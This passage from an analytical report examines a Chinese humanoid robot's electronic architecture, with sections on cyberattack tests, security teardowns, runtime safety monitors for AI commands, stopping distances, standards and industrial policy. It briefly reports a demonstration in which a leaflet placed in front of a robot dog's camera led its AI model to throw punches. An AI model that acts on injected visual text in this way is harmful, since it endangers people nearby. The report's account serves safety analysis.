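time = √(2 × 0.3 m ÷ 9.8 m/s²) = 0.25 s

A bus running at 4 kHz completes 1,000 exchanges in that time, and one running at 1 kHz completes 250. Both can report the dead joint almost at once, so bus speed hardly matters. To stay up, the robot needs a balance controller that can shift its weight to the other leg. If the robot was hanging from a support frame, as humanoids often do during tests, "safe operation" may only mean that the computer and the other joints kept working.

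### Flooding the network

In a flood attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the target can process. A gigabit Ethernet link can carry about 1.5 million small packets a second. If each packet takes 2 microseconds of processor time, receiving them all occupies three processor cores. On a robot that runs everything under standard Linux, this work can delay the balance controller.

Kyland's design should cope well with a flood of network traffic if Linux handles the outside connection, because the motion controller has its own cores and cable. A conventional robot with a second computer for motion control is protected in much the same way. On a single computer, engineers can reduce the effect by limiting incoming traffic. A flood test can distinguish robots that isolate motion control from those that don't, but either group could include both Chinese and foreign designs.

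It is also unclear which network the staff attacked. A flood on the joint cable would be a much harder test, because a device that ignored the AUTBUS schedule could disturb all the joints. Such an attack would be more dangerous than one over Wi-Fi but less likely, because the attacker would normally have to open the robot to connect the device.

A robot that survives a flood of messages can still be easy to break into, because an attacker whose commands it accepts as genuine doesn't need to overload it. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites weaknesses in authentication, the check that a message comes from someone entitled to send it. Researchers had found these weaknesses in commercial humanoids' connections over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and DDS, the messaging standard beneath ROS 2.

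ROS 2 has optional security functions that authenticate programs, encrypt their messages and restrict which programs may send commands to the motors. Surve and colleagues recommend them, among other defences. A conventional robot is much harder to attack with these functions switched on. The launch reports don't give the security settings of the robots that failed.

### Planting a virus

A Trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one. A robot can stop it in several ways. The robot may run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so the Trojan never starts. Access control may block the Trojan from the files and devices it needs. Or the Trojan may run inside Linux but fail to reach the motion controller because the hypervisor keeps the two systems apart.

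Only the last of these would be evidence for Kyland's partitioned design. Linux also supports signed software and access control, so a conventional robot that failed the test may have had those features switched off.

Incompatibility could also explain the result. A program built for Linux can't normally run on Intewell, just as a Windows program can't run on a phone. If the staff copied the same Linux Trojan to every robot and placed it on the Intewell side of the new one, it would have failed even if that robot had no defences. Incompatibility gives some protection against common malware, but very little against an attacker who writes a program for Intewell. A fair test would use a Trojan adapted to each system.

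A Trojan with an ordinary user's rights can do much less than one with an administrator's. The most useful test of Kyland's design would give the attacker full control of Linux and then check whether the motion controller still met its deadlines.

Even then, a Trojan that took over the AI program could do harm without crossing the partition, by sending harmful movement targets to the controller. The controller therefore also needs limits on which targets it will carry out.

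### What researchers found in the Unitree G1

Independent security studies of humanoids give far more detail than the launch reports. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and analyzes its software and network traffic. Mayoral-Vilches works for the robot security company Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security tool the study argues for. But the G1 is a useful comparison because it runs ROS 2 and Linux with a real-time option, which make up much of the architecture Kyland wants to replace. Its main processor, the Rockchip RK3588, is a Chinese design.

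In the study, Mayoral-Vilches rated the G1's security B+. The robot creates new passwords each time it starts, and it encrypts its configuration files in two layers. One layer depends on the individual robot's hardware, and more than 500 attempts to undo it failed. In a shorter paper on the same robot, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre call its security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

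Most of the weaknesses were basic. The other encryption layer used the same key in every G1, so anyone who recovered the key from one robot could use it on all of them. Any program on the robot could read a private key that helps prove the robot's identity to the manufacturer's servers. One program did not check that it was talking to a genuine server. The robot's version of ROS 2 had been out of support since May 2023, more than two years before the study.

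The G1 also sent regular reports to servers in China without notifying its user. Mayoral-Vilches describes the robot as a surveillance platform because it has cameras and microphones and can stream video. However, in the ten minutes of traffic that the study describes in detail, the two connections carried about 215 kilobytes, an average of 3 kilobits a second. That is far too little for video, and the messages contained data about the battery, joints and software. This is good evidence of undisclosed reporting, but it is not good evidence that the robot was sending recordings of people.

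The study omits how Mayoral-Vilches first gained access to the robot. That is responsible, but without it readers can't judge how hard a break-in would be. The study is strongest on what an intruder could find once inside.

China.com's (中华网) *GCSA安全研究团队发现某头部智能机器人厂商产品存在严重安全风险* (2026), a promotional text for a security alliance called GCSA, describes a more recent case in much less detail. It reports that GCSA researchers gained full control of the operating system in a robot from a leading manufacturer. The manufacturer provisionally confirmed the flaw on 13 November 2026. GCSA did not name the company or the model, and says the finding applies only to the sample it tested. The case suggests that commercial robots still have serious flaws, but it does not show which architecture is safer.

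### Architecture or configuration?

Most of the weaknesses in the G1 came from decisions that its manufacturer could have made differently on the same operating system.

| Weakness in the G1 | Main cause | Would Kyland's architecture remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same encryption key in every robot | Design of the manufacturer's software | No |
| Private key readable by any program | File settings | No |
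| Server check switched off | Program settings | No |
| Unsupported version of ROS 2 | Missing updates | Only if the robot didn't use ROS |
| Undisclosed reports to servers | Manufacturer's policy | No |
| Faults in Linux drivers for the processor | Driver code and kernel design | Partly, by confining the damage |
| Motion control and online services under one Linux system | Architecture | Largely |

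Kyland has a good case on the last two rows. On the G1, the main motion program, the voice assistant and the video connection all run under the same Linux system, so an intruder who enters through the voice assistant and gains administrator rights can interfere with the motion program. With Intewell, the same intruder would also have to break through the hypervisor. One of the driver faults that Mayoral-Vilches lists for the RK3588 could corrupt memory in the Linux kernel. A similar fault should do less damage with Intewell's microkernel.

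But no operating system can stop a manufacturer from giving all its robots the same key. The robot in Yichang could have any of the first five weaknesses, and tests with a power cut, a flood and a simulated Trojan would probably not reveal them. To find them, someone would have to inspect the robot's files, software versions and network traffic, as Mayoral-Vilches did with the G1.

The reported tests also don't cover attacks through the robot's camera. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a trade-press report from June 2026, describes a demonstration by the security company VicOne in Taiwan. A robot dog made a heart gesture when its AI model saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher put a leaflet with words about combat in front of the picture, the dog threw punches. The researcher changed only what the camera saw, so separating the AI from the motion controller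 would not have prevented the mistake.

### What would a convincing comparison look like?

The Yichang tests make it fairly likely that the new robot can survive mild versions of a joint failure, a flood and a Trojan. Its design should produce the results reported, and a competent state body reportedly carried out the tests. The claim that it outperforms conventional robots is much weaker, because "conventional" covers machines of very different quality.

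Surve and colleagues built a scoring method around 39 known attacks and 35 defences and applied it to three humanoids: Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit. The robots' scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 percent. These depend partly on the weights the researchers gave each risk, but the range is wide enough for the choice of comparison robot to decide a test's result.

The fairest comparison would be with the same robot using different electronics. LimX could build four versions, combining either Linux or Intewell with either EtherCAT or AUTBUS, and keep the body, power supply and balance controller the same. If only the AUTBUS versions kept their joints connected after a power cut, the bus would be the cause. The operating system would explain the Trojan result if the attack failed on both Intewell versions and succeeded on both Linux versions.

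Each version needs engineers who want it to succeed. The Linux robot should have current software, its security functions switched on, reserved processor cores and a limit on incoming traffic. Otherwise the test would compare Kyland's best work with a poorly configured Linux system. Attackers should have equal time and equally good documentation for each system, because a lack of public information about Intewell could make it look safer than it is.

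The testers should also define a pass before they start. An emergency stop can itself make a humanoid fall or hit something, as Bao and colleagues point out, so a conventional robot that shut down in the Yichang tests may have been following a safety rule better suited to a factory arm. The criteria could look like this:

| Test | Conditions to vary | What to record | A reasonable pass |
|---|---|---|---|
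| Power cut to a joint | Wrist, knee and ankle, both standing and walking | Joints that lose contact, tilt, time to a stable posture | Other joints stay connected and the robot reaches a planned safe posture |
| Network flood | Each outside connection, with rising traffic | Longest command delay, missed control cycles | No missed deadline in motion control |
| Trojan | Ordinary user's rights, then full control of Linux | Changes to motor commands, timing and protected memory | No movement outside preset limits |

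CNFOL mentions several rounds of tests but doesn't say how many. Even five passes out of five wouldn't rule out a high failure rate, because a robot that fails 45 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95 percent confidence that the robot fails less than 5 percent of the time would take 59 passes without a failure.

A few trials can reveal a large difference between two robots. If one passed all five and the other failed all five, the difference would probably not be due to luck. But the trials would not show whether the cause was the architecture, the settings or a loose connector in one machine, so testers should use several robots of each version.

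Short tests will also miss faults that appear only after weeks of vibration, heat and software updates. Industry insiders quoted in the second Securities Times article asked for more data from real workplaces and longer periods of operation. Once LimX sells the robot, outside researchers could add to this data without waiting for the centre to publish its own. Alias Robotics was able to take a G1 apart because it had its own.

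## Can the architecture keep an AI-driven robot within safe limits?

A motion controller needs limits on the commands it will carry out, because an AI can send harmful ones if it misreads a scene or is hijacked. In its launch coverage, CCTV News says the architecture sets hard safety boundaries for the robot's autonomous behaviour, ensures that the robot doesn't disrupt production or endanger people, and forms a safety "harness" for physical AI.

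Securities Times printed the same sentence. Ziniu News went further, writing that the design eliminates the risks of loss of control, damage to production and injury to people at the lowest level of the system. None of these reports specifies the boundaries, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a minimum distance from people. A boundary is "hard" only if the robot stays within it regardless of what the AI outputs, so the claim is testable in principle.

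### Li Qingdu's argument

Li Qingdu, who runs a machine-intelligence institute at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, makes the fullest case that the architecture can keep an AI-driven robot within safe limits. Li told Global Times that a reliable, secure and controllable system must stand between what an AI "thinks" and what a robot "does". Li sees the electronic architecture as that system, able to withstand faults and attacks and to keep the AI's behaviour within physical and system-level boundaries. Li also mentioned worries at recent robot competitions that the machines could collide with people.

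Nobody can inspect a neural network with billions of parameters and prove that it will never produce a dangerous movement. A short program that compares a few numbers with fixed limits is much easier to test, and engineers can sometimes prove that it works.

The next step in the argument, from there to the electronic architecture, is weaker, because an operating system and a bus deliver harmful commands as punctually as harmless ones. A program has to check the AI's commands against the safe limits before the robot acts, and Kyland's operating system is only a place where such a program could run. Li Qingdu made the remarks on the day of the launch, and Global Times does not report that they were based on any examination of the robot.

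### A gate between the AI and the motors

Engineers call such a program a runtime monitor because it checks commands while the robot is running. In every control cycle, it uses the robot's measured state to check whether the AI's proposed command would break a limit. It then passes the command on, alters it, or replaces it with a safe one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this arrangement as increasingly common, including in systems where a language model does the planning.

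| Limit | What the monitor has to measure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Joint angles | Stop the joint before its limit |
| Speed | Change in the joint angles | Slow the movement |
| Force | Motor current or force sensors | Soften the joint or back away |
| Distance to people | Camera or laser-scanner data | Slow down, stop or take up a safe posture |

Sensors in the joints measure position, speed and force. Distance to people is much harder to measure, because the monitor first has to detect them, usually with another neural network. If that network fails to detect someone, even a perfectly written monitor will pass a dangerous command.

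Kyland's partitioned design suits a monitor because one placed in Intewell's real-time system would keep running if Linux crashed or an intruder took control of it. The last check has to come just before the bus. On LimX's Oli, the balance controller is itself a neural network, so a monitor that checked only the targets going into it would miss the joint commands coming out.

The main advantage of a monitor is that engineers can retrain the AI without repeating the whole safety assessment. This would suit LimX, which improved Oli's performance largely through further training. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety assessment depend on the AI. If engineers measure how often a monitor misses a person while one AI is in charge, the result depends on where that AI moves the robot and which poses it uses. A retrained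 AI may make the robot lean further over a table, where the cameras see less, and the old figure would no longer apply.

### Simplex: a second controller in reserve

When the monitor rejects a command, something else has to drive the motors. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, pairs a controller that performs well but has no proof of safety with a simpler, verified backup. The monitor switches between them.

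Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Researchers have since applied it to robots that use ROS and to controllers that learn by trial and error. *GURU* also lists uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft, so the architecture has a longer record than humanoid robots do.

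*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, so it doesn't have to do the AI's task. For a factory arm, keeping it safe may mean slowing every joint to a standstill.

For a humanoid, the monitor has to hand over while the safe controller can still prevent a fall. Suppose the centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and the feet reach 10 centimetres in front of it when the robot stands straight. If the robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum, it can recover without taking a step only when:

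forward lean + forward speed × 0.3 s < 0.1 m

A robot leaning 5 centimetres forward and tipping at 0.1 metres per second has a total of 8 centimetres and can recover. At 0.2 metres per second the total is 11 centimetres, and it is too late for the monitor to intervene unless the safe controller can also make the robot take a step.

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. Engineers can often certify only part of this region, so the monitor takes over from the AI earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system that reduces this problem by keeping several safe controllers and working out the safe region for the current situation. The system, built for a mobile robot that follows a path, stayed safe when the researchers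 introduced faults and when an AI trained by imitation was driving. However, following a path is much easier than staying upright on two legs, and a verified controller that can always rescue a walking humanoid would be hard to build.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that the switching rule also has to suit the particular machine and job. Kyland could therefore sell the monitoring software, but the limits would have to come from LimX, which knows the robot's body, and from the customer, who knows the workplace.

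### Control barrier functions

Simplex takes control away from the AI completely for a while. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The monitor accepts a command only if it satisfies this inequality, in which α is a positive constant:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The test allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly close to it, and not at all when h is zero. If a command fails the test, the monitor usually chooses the closest permitted command.

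Take an elbow that must not bend beyond 90 degrees. Here h is 90 minus the elbow's angle, and it falls exactly as fast as the elbow bends, so the inequality becomes:

bending speed ≤ α × (90 − angle)

Suppose α is 5 per second and the AI keeps asking for 60 degrees per second.

| Elbow angle | Highest permitted speed | Speed the monitor sends on |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 150°/s | 60°/s |
| 80° | 50°/s | 50°/s |
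| 86° | 20°/s | 20°/s |
| 90° | 0°/s | 0°/s |

The monitor does not change the command until the elbow reaches 78 degrees. The joint then slows smoothly and takes about half a second to come within one degree of the limit. The monitor always lets through commands to straighten the arm.

The guarantee depends on the motor's brakes and on good measurements. In this example the elbow has to be able to lose speed at 300 degrees per second squared (5 × 60). A larger α would let it move faster near the limit but would demand harder braking. Engineers can also include the braking distance in h from the start:

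h = remaining distance − speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A humanoid's monitor has to satisfy many such inequalities simultaneously, and they can conflict. Suppose a person steps onto the spot where the robot has to put its foot to avoid falling. No command can then satisfy both the distance limit, which rules out the step, and the balance limit, which requires it. Designers have to decide in advance which limit to relax, or keep the robot slow enough near people that it rarely faces this conflict. Jäger and colleagues note that monitors that adjust commands can also cause chattering, in which the corrections switch rapidly back and forth and shake the machine.

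### How far does an arm travel before it stops?

Suppose a robot's arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second when somebody reaches into its path. The vision system takes 50 milliseconds to notice, the stop command waits for one bus cycle of 250 microseconds, and the arm then brakes at 10 m/s². It travels:

- 1.5 m/s × 0.05 s = 75 mm during the vision delay
- 1.5 m/s × 0.00025 s = 0.4 mm during the bus cycle
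- (1.5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 10 m/s²) = 113 mm while braking

The total is 188 millimetres, and the bus accounts for 0.2 percent of it. The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Vision delay | Bus cycle | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75 mm | 0.4 mm | 113 mm | 188 mm |
| Bus at 1 kHz instead of 4 kHz | 75 mm | 1.5 mm | 113 mm | 189 mm |
| Vision delay of 25 ms | 38 mm | 0.4 mm | 113 mm | 150 mm |
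| Braking at 20 m/s² | 75 mm | 0.4 mm | 56 mm | 132 mm |
| Arm at 0.75 m/s | 38 mm | 0.2 mm | 28 mm | 66 mm |

The 4 kHz rate that Kyland advertises shortens the arm's stopping distance by about one millimetre compared with an ordinary 1 kHz bus, whereas halving the arm's speed shortens it by 122 millimetres without new electronics.

A quicker path from the camera to the motors would help much more than a quicker bus. Ziniu News reports that vision and movement in the Yichang robot respond to each other within milliseconds, but the figure may describe only how long a finished result takes to get from the vision program to the motion controller. It probably doesn't cover the whole delay from a person's appearance to the stop command, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers a new one only every 33 milliseconds, and a neural network then has to process it. If that whole delay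 were 5 milliseconds, the arm would travel 68 millimetres less.

Oli's slow system runs fewer than five times a second. An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel more than 300 millimetres between runs, so a robot that works near people needs a separate, faster program to detect them.

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second also covers 320 millimetres during the 0.2 seconds taken up by the vision delay and braking. The monitor therefore has to react when the gap is still about half a metre. Detecting contact is not enough at this arm speed, because the arm would travel another 113 millimetres after touching someone. At 0.25 metres per second it would stop within 3 millimetres, and robots that are allowed to touch people have to move about that slowly.

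### Stopping without falling

These distances are valid only if stopping is safe, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, and the fall can be far more dangerous than being hit by the arm. A 55-kilogram robot like Oli releases more than 400 joules if its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, while a 4-kilogram arm moving at 1.5 metres per second carries 4.5 joules.

The American company Agility Robotics first used a remote emergency stop for its humanoid, Digit, then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in when the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

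Digit also gained a "category 1" stop. When somebody presses the emergency switch, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over, and then the power goes off, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Digit 5, which Agility introduced two weeks before the Yichang launch, has a wider choice of responses. It can move out of the way, stand still or sit down, depending on where it detects a person. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has a low centre of mass and needs little or no power to hold its position, so kneeling is a sensible answer to the falling problem. But if kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes more than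 three metres closer in that time, so the robot has to detect people much sooner than it would to stop an arm.

A promotional video is weak evidence of how well this works. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) still rates legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines. Agility has at least described its robot's safe postures and the computer that triggers them, while LimX and Kyland have not described either for the Yichang robot.

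Agility's design also shows the risk of Kyland's single computer. If the shared processor fails, the monitor fails too, and nothing can lower the robot to its knees. The launch reports don't mention a small separate safety computer, which would solve this but add some weight and cost.

Stop commands also need a dependable route to the joints. EtherCAT has an established safety protocol, FSoE, which heise covers in its article on Digit. Safety messages travel over the ordinary cable with their own checks, and a device that stops receiving valid ones goes into a safe state by itself. The launch reports mention no equivalent for AUTBUS. If there isn't one, EtherCAT has a clear advantage in the area where Kyland claims to be strongest.

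### Harmless movements with harmful results

A motion monitor can detect how fast a hand is moving but not what the hand is doing. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and fetch water for residents' pills. A robot could bring the wrong pills slowly and gently, at a proper distance from everyone, and the monitor would pass every command.

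Such mistakes could be frequent. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 errors a day. If one error in ten could hurt somebody and the monitor catches 99 percent of those, one dangerous error gets through every ten days. If the monitor recognises only half of the dangerous errors, because the other half look like ordinary movements, about five get through every day.

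Collision avoidance is also a late defence. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that if a robot has to rely on it, something has already gone wrong in the robot's decision-making. The robot dog in Taiwan that threw punches after its camera picked up a leaflet is an example. A distance limit could have kept the punches away from people, but it could not have corrected the AI's interpretation of the image.

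A program can check the robot's task as well as its movement by comparing each step of the AI's plan with a list of rules before the robot carries it out. These rules might forbid handling medicine without a nurse's confirmation, or opening the hand before the cup is over the table. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* mentions "shields" that similarly enforce rules about the order of events while an AI learns. *GURU* applies Simplex to whole tasks in engineering and operations, using a set of rules to choose between the AI's proposal and a validated program.

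Checks like these catch many mistakes that a motion monitor can't, but they depend on perception. A rule about medicine works only if the robot recognises the bottle. If the AI and the checker use the same camera and network, one error can affect both. A barcode reader on the medicine cabinet would give the checker an independent source of information.

Restricting the robot's work area is cruder and more dependable. A robot without access to the medicine cabinet can't hand out the wrong pills, however badly its AI fails. Agility has so far kept every Digit at its customers' sites behind physical barriers for the same reason. But such restrictions make the robot less useful, and Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls.

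A walking robot in a factory, with slow arms, a safe posture and a short list of tasks, could be reasonably safe with today's methods. In a home with children and pets, the monitor has to recognise far more situations than anyone can write rules for.

### Standards for robots that balance

In 2026 no finished international safety standard covered industrial humanoids as a whole. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, part 2 now includes the limits on the force and pressure of contact with people that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. These limits could sensibly apply to a humanoid's arms, but the standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around.

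ISO's proposal for a new standard cites this gap as its reason and identifies similar gaps in related standards. The proposal led to the ISO 25785-1 project, which covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, with further votes to come. Humanoid Liability estimates that ISO will publish it in 2027.

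| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 | Gap for a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their integration | New edition in 2025 | Risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Excludes robots that balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Revision unpublished in April | Excludes factories |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Committee draft in June | Excludes homes and public places |

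Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces closed to the public, and a separate second part will cover installing the robots there. Agility says it is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a document on the use of AI in safety functions, such as a network that detects people.

China has moved faster on standards specifically for humanoids. The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027, Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They include a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. The newspaper calls this a "red line", but it is only a suggestion. Keeping to it would still shorten the stopping distance. If a walking robot takes 50 milliseconds to detect a person and then slows gently at 1 m/s², it needs 150 millimetres to stop from 0.5 m/s and 550 millimetres from 1 m/s.

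The other requirements that Beijing Daily describes mostly concern ability. The joints' control cycle should be no longer than 1 millisecond, which a 1 kHz bus already achieves. A robot also has to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 percent of the time, but it could meet both requirements and still be dangerous. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the drafting of the standard's part on motion control. The center is also one of Kyland's partners in an industry consortium for domestic robot architectures, according to Securities Times, so Kyland should easily be able to learn what the standard requires.

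An international standard for legged robots, reported in September by iXBT (*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, 2026), is also about performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers have also been slow to adopt existing safety standards.

### Has the Yichang robot enforced any limits?

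No published evidence shows the Yichang robot enforcing a limit on its AI. The launch reports and the companies' statements don't describe a monitor, name a robot safety standard that the machine meets, or report a case in which the AI commanded a forbidden movement and the system blocked it. The state centre's tests covered damaged joints, a network attack and a virus, none of which requires the robot to check an AI command. Intewell's safety certificates apply to the operating system, which contains no information about where the robot's hand may go.

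LimX probably included such limits, since most industrial controllers can restrict a joint's angle and speed. But a robot with Linux and EtherCAT also has these features, so they don't justify the claim that the architecture ensures people's safety.

Engineers could test this directly at little cost. With the robot on a safety line, they could replace the AI with a program that deliberately sends bad commands, such as bending an elbow past its limit, swinging an arm at 3 metres per second, or stepping towards a dummy. They would record which commands reached the motors, how far each movement went, and whether the robot stayed on its feet. Repeating the test with Linux under full load, and again with Linux under an attacker's control, would show whether Kyland's partitions protect the monitor.

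Showing that the limits almost never fail is much harder. SIL 3, the level Kyland claims for Intewell, allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours for a safety function in continuous use. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, engineers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours. Engineers therefore also have to rely on analysis of the design, which outsiders can't check until LimX and Kyland publish it.

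## Why does China want its own architecture?

The Chinese government is mainly concerned about supply. A foreign government can cut off a company that buys its computers, software or network chips abroad, and since 2023 Chinese officials have been asking the robot industry to reduce this risk. Safety alone is a weak reason to replace Linux and EtherCAT, because engineers could add speed limits and a runtime monitor to a robot that uses both.

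### What does policy require?

In its 2023 guideline on humanoid robots, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology aimed for a safe and effective supply of core components by 2025 and a secure and reliable supply chain for the whole industry by 2027.

The ministry also asked for a "dedicated" operating system for humanoids, with real-time performance and high reliability, and for two kinds of chip, one for motion control and fast communication and the other for perception and planning. Kyland's architecture fits this list well. But the ministry did not ask for the operating system to be Chinese, and it set no minimum share of domestic parts. In the same guideline, it supported open-source development and encouraged foreign companies to open research centres and factories in China. It offers investment funds, help with stock-market listings and competitions, and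 sets no penalties for companies that keep their foreign suppliers.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has more authority. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) calls the plan's outline a primary framework. According to Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the government will develop AI models that combine a robot's brain and cerebellum, work on the robot's body and core components, and speed up the sale of humanoids. That passage doesn't mention operating systems or joint networks. "Domestic operating systems" appear in a separate list of basic and industrial software, next to software for controlling production. Intewell and MaVIEW therefore fit the plan better as factory software than as robot parts.

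Only eight of the plan's 20 main targets are binding, and these cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy, not robots. The government also promises better support for the first units, batches and versions of new products. Chinese programmes of this kind generally subsidise or insure early buyers, which gives companies a commercial reason to present a product as a first.

The third document is the national standard system that a ministry committee released in February 2026. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and users worked on it. Two of its six parts matter for Kyland. According to Tang's *China Releases Its First Humanoid Robot Standard System* (2026), the part on limbs and components covers communication modules, and the part on complete machines covers system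 software.

The system is a plan for later standards and does not specify which bus manufacturers must use. Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told China Electronics News reporter Yang (2026) that work on several mandatory national standards had begun but was still at the research stage. Those standards concern safety, not the origin of parts.

Much of the demand for standards comes from manufacturing problems. At the February meeting, the founder of the robot maker ROBOTERA described motors that moved abnormally because workers had spread the glue unevenly (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which a Chinese operating system wouldn't have prevented. A future standard that specified AUTBUS for the joints would help Kyland a great deal, but the committee's vice-chairs include the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot (Yang and Guo, 2026, *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid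 and embodied intelligence*). Both companies compete with LimX and would probably resist a rule that made them redesign every joint.

State-owned customers may have more influence than any of these documents. In June 2026 the ministry and the body that supervises China's largest state-owned companies started a programme to put humanoids into real workplaces. The sample entry on the application form describes ten robots in a battery factory that must plug in high-voltage test connectors with a success rate of at least 99 percent. Applicants list the products that others could adopt on a large scale, including the name of the operating system. The form doesn't require a Chinese operating system, but an applicant who wants to please the ministry may well choose one.

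### From components to the underlying system

Li Qingdu, who argued that the architecture keeps AI within safe limits, also told Global Times that the Yichang robot marks a move from making key components in China to controlling the system that connects them. Li said localisation is "not simply about replacing suppliers".

A Chinese company can design and make a motor drive, but if the robot uses EtherCAT, the drive has to follow a protocol that a German company controls. Similarly, a Chinese AI chip has to run networks that engineers developed with Nvidia's tools. The owner of such an interface strongly influences which products can connect and how the technology changes. If Chinese companies own the interface, they can replace the parts on either side of it without a foreign company's consent.

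This is a good argument, but the stages overlap more than Li suggests. Chinese robot makers still import some of their most precise components, so they are working on components and architecture at the same time. Control would also pass to Kyland rather than to the industry as a whole. LimX would no longer depend on Beckhoff for its joint network but would depend instead on a Chinese supplier that is also one of its investors.

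Li added that a domestic architecture puts the security of AI in the physical world "in our own hands". Chinese engineers can inspect and repair a system whose code they own, but they can already do the same with Linux because its code is public. Outside researchers can also inspect Linux far more easily than Intewell.

### Large numbers, imported precision

China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026). Xinhua took the figures from an unnamed report released at the World Robot Conference. Those figures imply a world total of about 41,000, but IDC counted nearly 25,000 for the same six months.

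Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. One humanoid in Xinhua's article, Bumi, is 98 centimetres tall, teaches children to program and dance, and has sold thousands of units online since April. A count that includes such products will be much higher than one limited to machines for work. The issue of China Electronics News that carried Yang's interview also reported that a Chinese platform for tracking humanoids had issued identity numbers to just over 28,000 of them by August. Manufacturers may not have registered every robot.

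Chinese manufacturers lead by a wide margin on any of these counts, but their sales are spread over many designs. The ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July. If 40,000 sales were split evenly among them, each model would have sold about 100 robots in six months. The typical model must have sold fewer, since a few large companies sell most of the robots. This makes a new architecture expensive, because engineers have to adapt it to each model.

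*Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, identifies three main weaknesses that the sales figures don't show. The first is software for training, sensing and control, where foreign companies such as Nvidia dominate. The second is high-end components. For precise positioning, robots use special ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, and Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan supply 90 percent of them. The third is precision. Chinese humanoids have trouble with fine work such as assembling cables or inserting small parts.

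Kyland's architecture partly addresses the first weakness, because it includes control software but not training software. It does nothing about ball screws. It probably does little for precision, because fine handwork depends mainly on AI, training data and the design of the hand. Experts told China Electronics News that China was 1.5 to 3 years behind foreign leaders in areas such as training frameworks and the integration of hardware and software. They said the hardest gap to close was in collecting data from working robots and using it to improve them.

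Price is another obstacle. Humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, according to MERICS, which cites a broker's estimate that they become worthwhile at 160,000. The estimate assumes that a robot pays for itself in two years by replacing one worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. But the founder of the robot maker UBTech said humanoids in factories were only half as efficient as people. At that rate, a robot would have to work two shifts a day to justify a price of 160,000 yuan, and one working a single shift could cost no more than 80,000.

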